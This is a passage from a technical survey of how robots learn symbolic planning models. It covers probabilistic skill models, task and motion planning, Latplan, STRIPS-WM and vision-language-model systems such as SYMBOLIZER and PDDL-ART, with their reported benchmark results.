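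`GoThru` changes the robot's position but does not affect the box. For such skills, the planner can compute the image by replacing the measurements that the skill changes and keeping the rest. STRIPS likewise carries over every fact that an operator does not mention. Konidaris and colleagues showed that a program can convert such skills into PDDL.

### From exact sets to probabilities

A robot that learns its start and effect sets from experience never gets the boundaries exactly right. This problem arose in a simulated playroom, where an agent moves a hand, an eye and a marker over objects. The skill for moving the hand always stops within 0.05 units of an object, and the agent can use the object from up to that same distance. If the agent even slightly overestimates how far from the object the hand can stop, or underestimates the distance from which it can use the object, the subset test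 fails and the planner rejects a plan that works.

Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. A start set becomes the probability that a skill can run in a given state, and an effect set becomes a distribution over the states in which the skill may end. The planner multiplies the probabilities that each step can run to get the probability that the whole plan can run. If `GoThru` can always start but leaves the robot in the right place for `PushThru` only nine times out of ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that both steps can run. Small failure rates compound, as they do with misread facts, so long plans need very reliable skills.

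They tested the approach in the playroom, in a computer game and on a real robot:

| | Playroom | Treasure Game | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 33 measurements, mostly distances | 9 numbers for positions, handle angles and a lock | Depth images, map position and 12 joint angles, compressed to 30 numbers |
| Skills supplied | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Data | None for the planning test; the researchers wrote the sets by hand | 4,000 skill runs | 167 skill runs |
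| Symbols | 20 | 30 | 12 in the final operators |
| Planning time | 2–3 milliseconds | 35–181 milliseconds | 4–5 milliseconds |

In the playroom, a simple planner that worked directly with the sets took one to three seconds, about a thousand times as long as an ordinary planner using the PDDL version. In the Treasure Game, the agent has to find a key, open doors and bring back treasure. The longest plan used 42 skills, or about 3,800 individual movements. The game's screen is 528 × 528 pixels, but the agent received positions and angles instead of the picture.

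The robot experiment came closest to using camera images. A robot named Anathema Device had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. Its camera measured the distance to each point in view instead of the colour. The robot learned symbols from these data, such as `symbol5`, which the researchers could recognise as "the cupboard is open" by looking at the shapes the symbol covered.

The robot Anathema could not open either container while holding the bottle. A bright lamp in the cupboard kept the robot from finding the bottle or a place to put it, and the open cupboard door blocked the lamp's switch. To bring the bottle from the cooler, Anathema opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard without the bottle, switched off the lamp, opened the cupboard, and then went back for the bottle. Switching off the lamp has no benefit until several steps later, which is a good argument for planning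 over purely reactive behaviours.

The learned operators also contained mistakes. One gave driving to the cupboard a 4 per cent chance of flipping the light switch, because the compression had distorted one of the recordings. Anathema had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard. It inferred that the bottle was there when the bottle was neither in the cooler nor in its hand, which works only if the bottle cannot be anywhere else.

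### What the robot still needs

The main assumption is that the skills already exist. The researchers programmed all ten of Anathema's skills and stuck printed markers on the bottle, the handles and the switch so that the skills could find them. The program that learned the symbols did not use the markers, but it depended on working skills. Option-discovery methods can learn options, though not yet reliably. Even *STRIPS-WM*, which learns its predicates from ordinary colour images, starts from a fixed library of high-level actions.

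The robot also has to check whether a skill can currently run, and its state has to include everything relevant. A closed cupboard hides the bottle, so the researchers gave Anathema a simple memory that filled hidden areas with what the camera had last recorded there. They also chose its practice actions by hand to cover enough different situations.

Finally, the learned symbols have no parameters, so Anathema's operators apply only to one cupboard and one cooler. In an office with 20 objects and 10 places, a robot would have to practise picking up every object in every place, and would need several examples of each of the 200 combinations.

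### When the symbols are right and the box is stuck

Some skills have start sets that no simple test can capture. Suppose the robot and the box are both in Room 1 and the door is open, but a heavy crate stands between the robot and the box. All the preconditions of `PushThru` in the symbolic model are true. The plan is therefore correct in the model, but the robot cannot carry it out.

Whether a robot can reach a box depends on the exact position of everything around it, so any action that moves an object may change whether the robot can reach the others. Operators with fixed add and delete lists cannot express this, so adding a predicate `Reachable(box1)` to the preconditions does not solve the problem. Konidaris and colleagues consider the difficulty fundamental. A robot needs either an approximate test that is sometimes wrong, or a second planner that works with the geometry and can make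 the first one search for another plan.

The second approach is called task and motion planning. A task planner chooses actions using symbols, and a motion planner looks for a path the robot can follow without hitting anything. *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2011) explains why a robot needs both. A motion planner can work out how to get to the phone but cannot decide that somebody needs to make a call. A task planner can decide that the robot should cross the living room, but it cannot find a path around the furniture.

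Like ABSTRIPS, their system ranks preconditions and postpones the less important ones. Unlike ABSTRIPS, it carries out the first step of a coarse plan before it works out the details of the rest. In their main example, a simulated robot has to wash object A and put it in a storage room, with objects B, C and D in the way:

1. The coarse plan has two steps, washing A and putting it in storage. Before it can wash A, the robot has to pick it up and take it to the washer.
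2. A fast geometric program finds a path for picking up A and calculates the swept volume, which is all the space that the robot and A would pass through. The planner adds the precondition that this space must be clear.
3. B and C are in that space. The program suggests a parking place for B, finds that C blocks the way to it, and suggests a place for C too.
4. The robot moves C and then B, puts A in the washer and washes it.
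5. Only now does the system plan the trip to the storage room, starting from the spot where A actually ended up. The robot picks up A, and the planner then finds D in the way. The robot has to put A down, move D and pick A up again.

The geometric program is necessary because there are infinitely many possible paths and parking places. A classical planner would try every value of a variable, while this system considers only the few the program generates. A follow-up paper, *Integrated Robot Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012), describes a logical notation with names for positions, grasps, paths and regions, so the planner can reason about a path as it would about a box.

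Committing to each step early saves the system a lot of search, but in this example it also leads to one unnecessary pick-up. The consequences would be worse if the robot could not undo a step, for instance after gluing two parts together. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez designed the method for places such as homes, where there is usually room to move things aside and few mistakes are permanent.

### Current methods and their inputs

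*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) divides task and motion planners into two groups. Some first search for a symbolic plan and then sample positions, grasps and paths that would make it work. Others solve for the actions and the geometry together, as one set of constraints. When a planner of the first kind finds no sample that works, a crate may be blocking every path, or there may be a clear path that it didn't sample. It can draw more samples or look for a different symbolic plan. An overview on the website Robohub calls such backtracking an unavoidable part of planning.

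Geometry is thus a common reason why a hierarchy lacks the downward refinement property, since a plan can be valid at the symbolic level but have no detailed version. To reduce failed attempts, researchers have trained neural networks to predict which symbolic actions are possible in a given scene. Chen and colleagues avoid the search altogether with BISON, a system that learns symbolic rules from demonstrations, along with a neural network that turns each symbolic action into movements. When the researchers left out the movements, the rules solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute.

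These planners connect symbols to geometry, but they must be given the geometry. In the washing example, the system started with a three-dimensional model containing the position, orientation and shape of every object. It calculated from these numbers whether A was in the washer or B overlapped a path, and never had to find A or B in a picture. BISON similarly receives a list of the visible objects with measurements for each, and a function that converts these measurements into facts. Chen and colleagues cite other research on extracting both from raw sensor data.

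Geometric checks also need more accurate information than most predicates do. A robot can often tell from a single picture that a crate is in Room 1, but the path around the crate depends on its depth, and the picture may show only the front. If a robot 60 cm wide measures a gap as 62 cm with an error of up to 3 cm, the gap may be too narrow.

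## Learning symbols from unlabelled images

Latplan, which Asai and Fukunaga presented in 2018, learns true-or-false facts and operators from images alone, without a list of objects or measurements. It trains on pairs of images, one from before an action and one from after it, with no labels for the actions or objects. A fuller version from 2022, which they wrote with Hiroshi Kajino and Christian Muise, turns these facts and operators into a PDDL file that an ordinary planner can use.

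One of the test problems is the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame with one empty square. Each picture has 42 × 42 grey pixels, or 1,764 numbers. To solve a puzzle, Latplan takes a picture of the scrambled tiles and a picture of the solved puzzle:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns both pictures into strings of bits. These are the initial state and the goal.
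2. A standard planner called Fast Downward searches for a sequence of learned operators that leads from the first string to the second.
3. Another network, the decoder, turns each intermediate string back into a picture, so that a person can follow the plan.

Nothing in the program refers to tiles, squares or sliding.

### From pixels to bits

The encoder and decoder form an autoencoder. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's picture closely resembles the original. The decoder receives only the bits, so they must contain whatever distinguishes one picture from another. The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, so distinguishing them takes at least 19 bits, and the researchers tried using 50, 100 and 300.

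Bits are awkward to train. Training works out how a small change in the network would affect the error, but a small change usually makes no difference to a value that the program then rounds to 0 or 1. Rounding only after training does not work either, because the decoder has never practised on zeros and ones. Latplan therefore makes its bits discrete gradually. For each bit the encoder produces a number *ℓ*, and the value that goes to the decoder is

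*z* = σ((*ℓ* + noise) / *τ*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The "temperature" *τ* falls from 5 to 0.5 during training. Without the noise, *ℓ* = 3 gives 0.65 at first and 0.998 at the end. Once training is over, the program uses a simple threshold: the bit is 1 if *ℓ* is positive and 0 otherwise.

### Finding the actions

The image pairs have no labels showing which ones depict the same action. The simplest method in the 2018 paper does not need those labels because it makes a separate operator for every pair. The bits of the first picture become the precondition, and the bits that differ become the add and delete lists. Given every possible transition, Latplan found an optimal solution to an 8-puzzle that requires 31 moves, the most any 8-puzzle needs. But the puzzle has 967,680 transitions, and this method produces no operator for any that are missing from the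 data.

The second method uses another autoencoder. The first half takes the bits from before and after an action and outputs one of 128 labels. The second half takes that label and the earlier bits, and is trained to reproduce the later bits. Because the second half already has the earlier bits, the label only needs to encode what changed. Sliding the 8 up from a certain square can therefore get the same label wherever the other tiles are. A separate network learns to reject impossible moves.

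With this method, Latplan solved 72 to 100 per cent of the puzzles seven random moves from the goal, but only 6 to 75 per cent of those 14 moves away. Asai and Fukunaga attribute the failures to the three-minute time limit. The actions' effects existed only inside the networks, so the search had to run the networks for every new state and could not use the heuristics that planners calculate from add and delete lists.

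### Forcing the effects into two lists

A network that receives both the label and the earlier bits can learn effects that depend on the state in complicated ways. Translating them into PDDL can produce a file too large for any planner. The 2022 version prevents this by restricting how an action can change a bit. The program converts the old bit into a number, *m*(0) or *m*(1), where *m*(0) is the smaller. It adds a number *e* that depends only on the action, and the new bit is 1 if the sum is positive. With *m*(0) = −1 and *m*(1) = 1, for example:

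| *e* | If the old bit is 0 | If the old bit is 1 | Effect of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sum 2, new bit 1 | Sum 4, new bit 1 | Adds the fact |
| −3 | Sum −4, new bit 0 | Sum −2, new bit 0 | Deletes the fact |
| 0 | Sum −1, new bit 0 | Sum 1, new bit 1 | Leaves it alone |

No single value of *e* can turn 0 into 1 and also 1 into 0, because it would have to raise the smaller number above zero and push the larger one below zero. Every action therefore has fixed add and delete lists, as STRIPS requires.

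This version also trains the codes and the actions together, so the codes adapt to the restriction, which can reduce the number of operators needed. For example, eight states can be arranged like the corners of a cube, with each action moving along an edge. If each state's three bits are its coordinates, six operators are enough, one to set and one to clear each bit. In the researchers' example of the same cube with shuffled codes, 18 are needed.

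Latplan learns preconditions by applying the same mechanism backwards, predicting the earlier bits from the later ones. Previously, it used as preconditions the bits that always had the same value when an action took place. The change raised the number of correct plans from 1 to 33 out of 40 in a world of stacked blocks and from 14 to 39 out of 40 in Sokoban.

### The puzzle tests

Asai and Fukunaga tested the 2022 version on six kinds of puzzle. The 15-puzzle is a photograph of a mandrill cut into tiles. In LightsOut, pressing a light on a 5 × 5 grid switches that light and its neighbours, and a second version distorts the picture with a swirl. There were 40 problems in each set, and the planner had ten minutes for each. A correct plan in the learned PDDL file may not be possible in the real puzzle, so the researchers wrote programs to check the decoded pictures. These are the results with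 the best of the four search methods they tried:

| Puzzle | Image pairs collected | Plans found | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, standard goal | 5,000 | 40 | 39 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | The same 5,000 | 36 | 33 |
| 15-puzzle | 20,000 | 40 | 32 |
| LightsOut | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with swirl | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Stacked blocks | 20,000 | 34 | 33 |
| Sokoban | 20,000 | 40 | 39 |

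Latplan found plans for 270 of the 280 problems, and 256 of those plans were valid. The invalid plans included images of blocks floating in the air, a second tile numbered 6, or two players in a Sokoban puzzle.

The totals somewhat overstate Latplan's performance, because the researchers trained 30 configurations for each puzzle and reported the one that solved the most test problems. A single training run would probably do worse. The blocks and Sokoban data also contained more pictures than there are states, so the system had little to generalise to except new transitions. LightsOut is better evidence, because it has over 33 million states and Latplan learned it from 5,000 pairs.

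The tests also showed that heuristics designed for hand-written PDDL files can help with bits from a neural network, which was not guaranteed. The heuristics reduced the number of states the planner examined, and the best one cut the search time by about a factor of ten.

The 2022 version did unexpectedly badly on the Towers of Hanoi. It solved none of the 20 problems with four disks and four pegs, although that puzzle has only 256 states. It solved 12 of 20 with three disks and nine pegs, and none with more disks. The 2018 system had solved a four-disk puzzle, but only when it had every transition. The 2022 network may have seen too few examples to learn that the top row of the picture matters, because the smallest disk reaches that row in only four of the 256 states, when all the disks are on one peg.

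### One situation, several codes

An autoencoder can reproduce its pictures almost perfectly and still be a poor basis for planning. If it has more bits than it needs, the decoder learns to ignore the spare ones, and their values can change at random. Two nearly identical pictures of the same puzzle then get different codes, and the planner treats them as different states. It may explore the same situation several times or, worse, fail to find a path that exists, because one action leads to one code for a situation and the next action is possible only from another.

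Asai and Fukunaga removed one source of randomness by dropping the noise after training. The other remedy changes a penalty that the standard training method applies to each bit. If *q* is the probability that the bit is 1, the penalty is

*q* ln(*q*/*ε*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *ε*)).

The penalty is zero when *q* = *ε*. The usual choice is *ε* = 0.5, which pushes a bit that carries no information towards being 0 or 1 at random. With *ε* = 0.1, the penalty at *q* = 0.5 is about 0.51, so a spare bit settles at 0 unless setting it to 1 helps represent the image. This has been compared to the closed-world assumption, under which planners treat unlisted facts as false.

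With the new setting, adding noise to the pictures changed the codes less, and the planner less often ran out of states to search without finding a plan. The number of valid plans rose modestly, from 248 to 256 out of 280 with clean pictures and from 236 to 238 with noisy ones.

### STRIPS-WM: predicates without reconstruction

*STRIPS-WM*, by Ajith and Chamzas at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, does not use a decoder. A decoder has to reproduce everything in the picture, including details that make no difference to what a robot can do. The training data are again images from before and after an action, but each pair comes with a number that identifies the action. The number stands for one action on one object in one place, so picking up a lemon from slot 2 has a different number from picking one up from slot 6. The system receives the numbers without their meanings. It learns in three stages.

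The method first builds a graph. An encoder reduces each picture to a code of five or seven numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. A second network predicts the next picture's code from the current code and the action's number, and its prediction error is the main training signal. Prediction would be trivial if every picture had the same code. To prevent this, a third network is trained to identify the action from the two codes. Each distinct code becomes a node, and each recorded action becomes an arrow between two nodes.

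Next, a constraint solver looks for predicates and operators that explain the graph. It assigns a string of bits to every node and chooses the preconditions, add list and delete list of every action, all at once. The solution has to meet three requirements:

- An action's preconditions hold at every node where the data contain that action.
- Its add and delete lists turn the bits of the node before the action into those of the node after it.
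- Its preconditions fail at every node where the data do not contain it.

The solver may break the second and third requirements, but it does so as rarely as possible. Among equally good solutions, it picks the one with the shortest effect lists, then the shortest preconditions. The third requirement is partly a guess, since the robot may never have tried the action there. It is still essential, because without it an action with no preconditions would fit the data. When Ajith and Chamzas removed it in two of their tests, the solver used only two different states and planning success fell to zero.

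In the last stage, a network learns to predict the solver's bits directly from images. The planner can then use the learned operators to search from a new pair of images.

The researchers tested STRIPS-WM on stacks of three identical blocks and on a dinner table with five objects and seven places for them, in simulation and with real photographs. For each distance between start and goal, they tried 200 pairs of images. STRIPS-WM always reached the goal with the blocks and with the real photographs. With the simulated table, its success rate fell as plans grew longer.

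The real photographs also produced unstable symbols. The encoder gave 111 codes to 71 table arrangements, but the solver assigned the same bits to the duplicates, leaving exactly 71 states. Search solved 93.5 per cent of the problems on the original graph and 100 per cent on the 71-state graph.

Four other methods did worse overall, although one that searches a graph of recorded transitions also solved the block problems. Two others searched with STRIPS-WM's prediction network but without its predicates. The comparison with the fourth, Latplan, is weaker than it looks because Ajith and Chamzas used a 2020 version, which lacks the improved preconditions of 2022, and adapted it to use their action numbers. This version merged the 16 block states into 13 and solved 67 of 600 problems. When the researchers passed the same 13 states to their constraint solver, the number rose to 113. The solver's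 better operators helped, but they could not restore distinctions that the encoder had lost.

These success rates are all for arrangements and transitions that the data cover. In one dinner-table problem, the system planned 20 actions when four would have been enough, because the shorter route passes through an arrangement missing from the recordings. In a physics simulation with a robot arm, the success rate was lower still. The arm sometimes dropped an object between two of the seven places. The system had no state for this, so it could not recover.

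### Learning operators when the predicates are given

The operators of Latplan and STRIPS-WM have no parameters. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) describes a system for learning operators with parameters, such as `PushThru(b, d, r1, r2)`, but this system receives much more information. It is given the names of the predicates and actions, the types of their parameters, and a list of the objects. For each recorded sequence, it also receives the complete facts at the start and the end, but only images in between. It must infer which facts hold in those images, which action took place at each step, and the preconditions and effects of each action.

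One network estimates the probability of each fact from a picture, and another estimates which action connects two successive states. A third component, which the group had developed earlier for sequences with known actions, learns the operators as probabilities. It predicts the next state with a softened version of the STRIPS rule:

*p′* = *p* × (1 − del) + (1 − *p*) × add.

If a fact has a probability of 0.1 and the action adds it with probability 0.9 and never deletes it, the new probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the first network's output for the next picture.

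The networks can reinforce each other's mistakes. For example, picking a block up from the table looks much like picking it up from another block, and a system that confuses the two may learn operators that fit the mistake. Xi and colleagues therefore regularly pass some of the sequences to an optimisation program, which finds states, actions and operators that are logically consistent and as close as possible to the networks' estimates. The networks then train on these results. This helped considerably in most of the tests, and the system could recover the true operators without error.

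| | Latplan | STRIPS-WM | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action took place | Not given | Given as a number | Not given, but the possible actions are |
| Predicates | Learned, as bits | Learned, as bits | Names and parameter types given |
| Objects | Not given | Not given | Given |
| Known facts | None | None | First and last state of each sequence |
| Operators apply to new objects | No | No | Yes, within the given types |

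### Limits of the learned symbols

Programs drew all of Latplan's test pictures from a fixed viewpoint. The 8-puzzle used the same image of each digit throughout, and Asai and Fukunaga expect the system to fail on digits that are shifted, rotated or written in a very different style. The photographs in the STRIPS-WM tests are more realistic, but they show one table with a small set of objects. Images from a camera that moves with a robot from room to room would be a much harder test.

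Each picture also has to show the whole state, so the codes could not represent a box hidden in another room. Xi and colleagues make the same assumption about their intermediate pictures. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) drops this assumption and aims to learn operators with parameters from pictures that don't fully determine the state.

The bits a network learns for four blocks do not extend to a fifth. Latplan has to be retrained from scratch, and STRIPS-WM at least needs more data. Both systems also take the goal as a complete image, because nobody knows which bits stand for a single goal fact such as `InRoom(box1, room2)`.

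The learned files show how hard it would be to find out. In the simulated dinner table, STRIPS-WM learned this operator for picking up the lemon from slot 2:

```
precondition:  b27 is true; b10, b24 and b29 are false
add list:      b10, b15
delete list:   none
```

No bit seems to mean "the lemon is in slot 2", since picking up the lemon would have to delete such a bit. The planner needs only the pattern of bits as a whole, but a person would find it much harder to check the file for mistakes without bits that have readable meanings.

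### None of these systems learns a hierarchy

Latplan, STRIPS-WM and the system of Xi and colleagues each learn a single level of facts and operators. A hierarchical planner could read the PDDL files that the first two produce, but it might not find useful levels in them.

ABSTRIPS requires a person to rank the predicates, which is hardly possible when they have names like `b10` and `b27`. It also keeps the entire goal at every level of abstraction. A goal picture fixes every bit, so even the coarsest plan would have to get all the details right.

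ALPINE is a better candidate because it needs no ranking and drops details from the goal as well, but it places conditions on the same level if achieving either one may change the other. In Latplan's blocks world, an average action changes about 24 of the 100 bits, so ALPINE would probably put most of the bits on one level. STRIPS-WM favours short effect lists, which should help, though nobody has designed its bits to separate important conditions from details. That would require an additional training objective, such as rewarding codes in which some bits stay fixed while the planner fills in the rest.

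HTN planning would require tasks and methods as well as operators. Latplan can supply example plans, but programs that learn methods also need a specification of what each task should achieve. CurricuLAMA derives this from landmarks, which a planner can compute from a learned or handwritten PDDL file. The resulting methods would still apply only to particular objects, because Latplan's operators have no parameters. Xi and colleagues rely on a person to supply the predicates, and the operators they learn have parameters and readable names, so a person could also write methods for them in the usual way.

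## Using vision-language models to supply the symbols

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. It can usually recognise an open door without anyone collecting labelled pictures of that door. It answers in words, so a person can read the resulting symbols and state a goal as a single fact, which Latplan and STRIPS-WM do not allow.

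Researchers use VLMs for planning in three ways. Suppose a picture from a ceiling camera shows the robot in Room 2, the box in Room 1 and the door between the rooms closed.

If a person has written the predicates and operators, the VLM only has to supply the facts. A program turns each possible fact into a question, such as "Is the door open?" The VLM's answers put `InRoom(robot, room2)` and `InRoom(box1, room1)` on the list and leave out `DoorOpen(door1)`. A classical planner then plans for the robot to open the door, go through it and push the box back, just as it would if someone had typed in the facts.

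If nobody has written the predicates, the VLM can propose them too. Given pictures of somebody opening a door and moving a box, it suggests predicates such as `DoorOpen(d)` and an operator that makes `DoorOpen(d)` true. It then describes the ceiling picture using the predicates it proposed, and a classical planner again does the search.

A VLM can also work without facts or a planner. It receives the picture and the instruction "put the box in Room 2" and writes "open the door". A second network turns this sentence into movements. The VLM then receives a new picture and writes the next sentence.

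### Classifiers for one kitchen

Before VLMs, researchers had to train a program to recognise each predicate. Kase, Paxton and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Task Execution from Pixels through Deep Planning Domain Learning*, did this for one simulated kitchen, in which a robot arm put a can of spam or a box of sugar into a drawer. Their domain had 21 operators and 42 predicates, such as whether the drawer was open or the gripper was around the handle. One network estimated the value of each predicate from the last three camera images and the arm's joint angles. It learned from recordings that included the correct values. Another network turned each operator into a movement.

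The system put away the spam in 90 per cent of 20 trials and the sugar in 85 per cent. A single network without predicates never completed either task. Like Shakey's PLANEX, the program kept checking which possible step of the plan was closest to the goal, so it could recover from unexpected changes. When the researchers moved the spam just as the gripper was closing around it, the robot still picked it up in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the single network. It could also put away both objects in turn, which it had never done in training. But adding a new predicate, such as whether a tap is running, would require new recordings and retraining the network.

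### Reading facts or choosing actions

A VLM needs no such training, but it is not obvious whether it should supply facts to a planner or choose the actions itself. Merler and colleagues designed ViPlan to compare the two. They averaged the results of five open models, with four variants of each approach:

| | Coloured blocks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM reads facts and a planner searches | 46% | 5% |
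| The VLM chooses the actions | 9% | 34% |

The block pictures show the whole state clearly, and the order of moves matters. The household pictures show only part of a home, but general knowledge helps a lot with the tasks. For example, a model needs little information from the picture to plan for the robot to open a cupboard before taking something out.

The researchers tested this explanation by giving one model blank pictures. When the model planned directly, its success rate fell from 16 to 4 per cent on the blocks tasks but stayed at 24 per cent on the household tasks. It was apparently solving the household tasks from the text, which included the goal, the available actions and information about hidden objects.

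Models that chose the actions often repeated an impossible action or gave an answer the program could not process. Asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help, and for models writing full household plans, it reduced the success rate from 39 to 23 per cent.

### SYMBOLIZER: search without written operators

A system from April 2026 needs predicates but no operators. Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026), in *SYMBOLIZER*, combine a VLM with a simulator and a search program:

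1. A program turns the predicates and object types into a typed schema, which is a template for permitted answers. The template for `Connects(d, r1, r2)`, for example, has places for one door and two rooms.
2. The VLM lists the objects in the picture, giving each a name and one of the permitted types.
3. The VLM lists the facts that are true. It can fill each place in a predicate only with a name of the right type from its own list.
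4. The VLM translates the user's goal from words into facts in the same way.
5. The search program looks for a sequence of actions that makes the goal facts true.

The schema blocks invalid output while the VLM is generating it, so the VLM cannot label the same object "red block" in one fact and "red square" in another, or list a box as connecting two rooms. It can still wrongly list a closed door as open. Listing only the true facts also saves work. With ten blocks, a program that asked separately about each possible case of one block being on another would need 90 questions.

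As with the Atari planners, a simulator replaces the operators. The search program prioritises states with fewer unmet goal facts. If the only goal is `InRoom(box1, room2)`, this number stays at one until the task is done, so the program breaks ties in favour of states with new combinations of facts.

Azirar and colleagues first tested SYMBOLIZER on six sets of problems with blocks, the Towers of Hanoi and a kitchen. It solved 60 to 100 per cent of the problems in each set, compared with 12 to 44 per cent when a VLM wrote the whole plan. Using the VLM to guide the search as well changed the success rate on only one set, raising it from 95 to 100 per cent.

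They then ran SYMBOLIZER on ViPlan with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, an inexpensive model. The table compares it with ViPlan's own two methods, first with the best of more than 20 models for each group of tasks and then with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

| Tasks | SYMBOLIZER | Choosing actions, best model | Reading facts, best model | Choosing actions, same model | Reading facts, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
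| Blocks, simple | 100% | 84% | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| Blocks, medium | 100% | 48% | 76% | 92% | 20% |
| Blocks, hard | 76% | 12% | 48% | 44% | 0% |
| Household, simple | 92% | 92% | 28% | 8% | 44% |
| Household, medium | 88% | 52% | 4% | 0% | 48% |
| Household, hard | 40% | 36% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

SYMBOLIZER tied with the best earlier result on the simple tasks and beat it on all the others. The last two columns reverse ViPlan's original pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did better on the blocks tasks when it chose the actions and better on the household tasks when it read facts from the images, so the better method for a given task depends on the model.

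The household scores are weak evidence that SYMBOLIZER can read pictures, because it received the household states as text descriptions, whereas ViPlan's methods had to use pictures along with text about hidden objects. SYMBOLIZER could also try out actions in the simulator before choosing a plan. The block results are more convincing because the input was an image.

People still have to supply the predicates with their argument types, up to ten worked examples for each prompt, the simulator and the robot's skills. Writing a simulator can take more work than writing operators, although many robotics laboratories already have one. SYMBOLIZER also treats every fact it reads as certain, and Azirar and colleagues leave the geometry of the robot's movements to future work.

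*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes another system, which plans with several hypotheses about the initial state shown in a picture. It gives the example of a robot sorting books. When a book is close to the gripper, the robot may seem to be holding it already, and a planner that accepts only this hypothesis will leave out the step of picking it up. On ViPlan's household images, the system solved 86.7 per cent of the simple tasks, 57.1 per cent of the medium ones and 66.7 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 40, 21.4 and 0 per cent for a method that committed to one hypothesis. The scores for the hard tasks are multiples of a third, so there may have been very few hard tasks.

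### Inventing predicates from demonstrations

If nobody has chosen the predicates, a VLM can easily suggest too many. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the VLM propose many predicates and use a separate program to select from them. Their system, pix2pred, starts from fewer than 15 demonstrations, each a series of pictures labeled with the names of the objects and of the skill used between consecutive pictures. People also supply the skills and a few predicates for stating goals.

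The VLM lists facts that might matter in each demonstration, and the program replaces the object names with variables to form candidate predicates. The VLM then labels each candidate true or false in each picture. Finally, the program searches for a small set of predicates, and operators that use them, for efficient planning. This step also removes predicates that the VLM labels unreliably.

In one experiment with pix2pred, people demonstrated wiping a table and throwing away an object, and the system invented a predicate for a table with nothing on it. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, then had to wipe a table in a different room and put the eraser away afterwards. The eraser was in a bin, so the robot had to tip out the bin and clear the table before wiping it. The robot solved two long tasks of this kind. In three simulated domains, pix2pred had the highest success rates of the methods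 compared.

Its main weakness is that the VLM can misread pictures. A single misreading may make a real precondition seem false in an example where the skill worked, so the program accepts preconditions that hold in most of the examples. The demonstrations also contain only successful actions, so they never show what happens when a condition is missing.

*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) starts from a single demonstration and has the VLM write complete PDDL files, which the system then corrects. The VLM receives pictures from the demonstration, a short description of the task, a list of objects and the names of the available actions. It must infer the predicates, the initial state, the goal, and each action's parameters, preconditions and effects.

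Before the robot moves, the system checks that the files are valid, that a planner can find a plan, that the initial state matches the first picture and that the plan fits the description. The robot then carries out the plan in simulation. The system matches the robot's movements to parts of the demonstration and has the VLM judge whether each action's preconditions and effects hold in both the simulation and the demonstration. The VLM can also use one tool to measure distances and another to look up earlier facts. After an error, it rewrites as little of the files as possible.

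The tests, published in August 2026, included engine maintenance. To change the oil, the robot takes off the oil cap, pours in the oil and puts the cap back. If the goal is only that the cap is fastened, the goal is already met at the start, and the planner returns an empty plan. The VLM therefore has to invent a predicate, such as `IsOpenedOnce(cap)`, for something the final picture cannot show.

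Kamale and Berenson ran each task ten times with GPT-5.5 and counted a trial as a success if the plan matched the demonstrated task:

| Task | Actions needed | VLM writes the plan after reasoning step by step | PDDL-ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the oil level | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Remove and replace the oil cap | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Change the oil filter | 9 | 30% | 80% |
| Change the oil | 11 | 60% | 90% |
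| Fetch cooking items, 5 objects | 17 | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch cooking items, 12 objects | 37 | 80% | 90% |
| Average | | 78.3% | 93.3% |

The VLM did better on the 37-action cooking task than on the filter change, so the number of actions does not explain which tasks were hard. Most of PDDL-ART's advantage came from the corrections. Without them, it succeeded in 55 per cent of trials, fewer than the VLM did when it wrote the plan directly. With only the checks before execution, it succeeded in 76.7 per cent. Corrections can also do harm. In the longer cooking task, the planner found a plan in all ten trials before the execution stage but in only nine after it.

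PDDL-ART had more information than the VLM that planned directly. Its demonstration included the positions of the gripper and all relevant objects at every moment, and it could learn from a trial run. Its files also cover only the demonstrated task.

In *TANDEM* (2026), the VLM defines new predicates in plain language, such as "x is open", and uses these definitions to check whether the predicates hold in images. It also writes operators for steps the robot cannot perform on its own, which a human carries out by controlling the robot remotely. The planner can include these steps in a plan like any others.

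### Instructions as the middle level

PDDL-ART and pix2pred both produce one level of operators above the robot's skills. Many current robots have a hierarchy without operators. The VLM passes short instructions in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns each instruction and the camera images into movements. The VLA usually learns from short recordings, so it may be able to put a mug on a plate but not clear a kitchen.

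*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this arrangement and describes it in terms of options. The VLM chooses an instruction, the VLA acts as the option's policy, and a termination condition determines when the VLM should look again and write another instruction. This loop has no equivalent of an initiation set, so the VLM can give any instruction at any time.

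The researchers compared a VLA alone with a simple hierarchy and an improved one. In simulation, each figure is an average over five tasks, with 200 trials per task. In the real-world test, a two-armed robot had to put each piece of fruit on a plate of the same colour.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Instructions that need interpretation | Fruit placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
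| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
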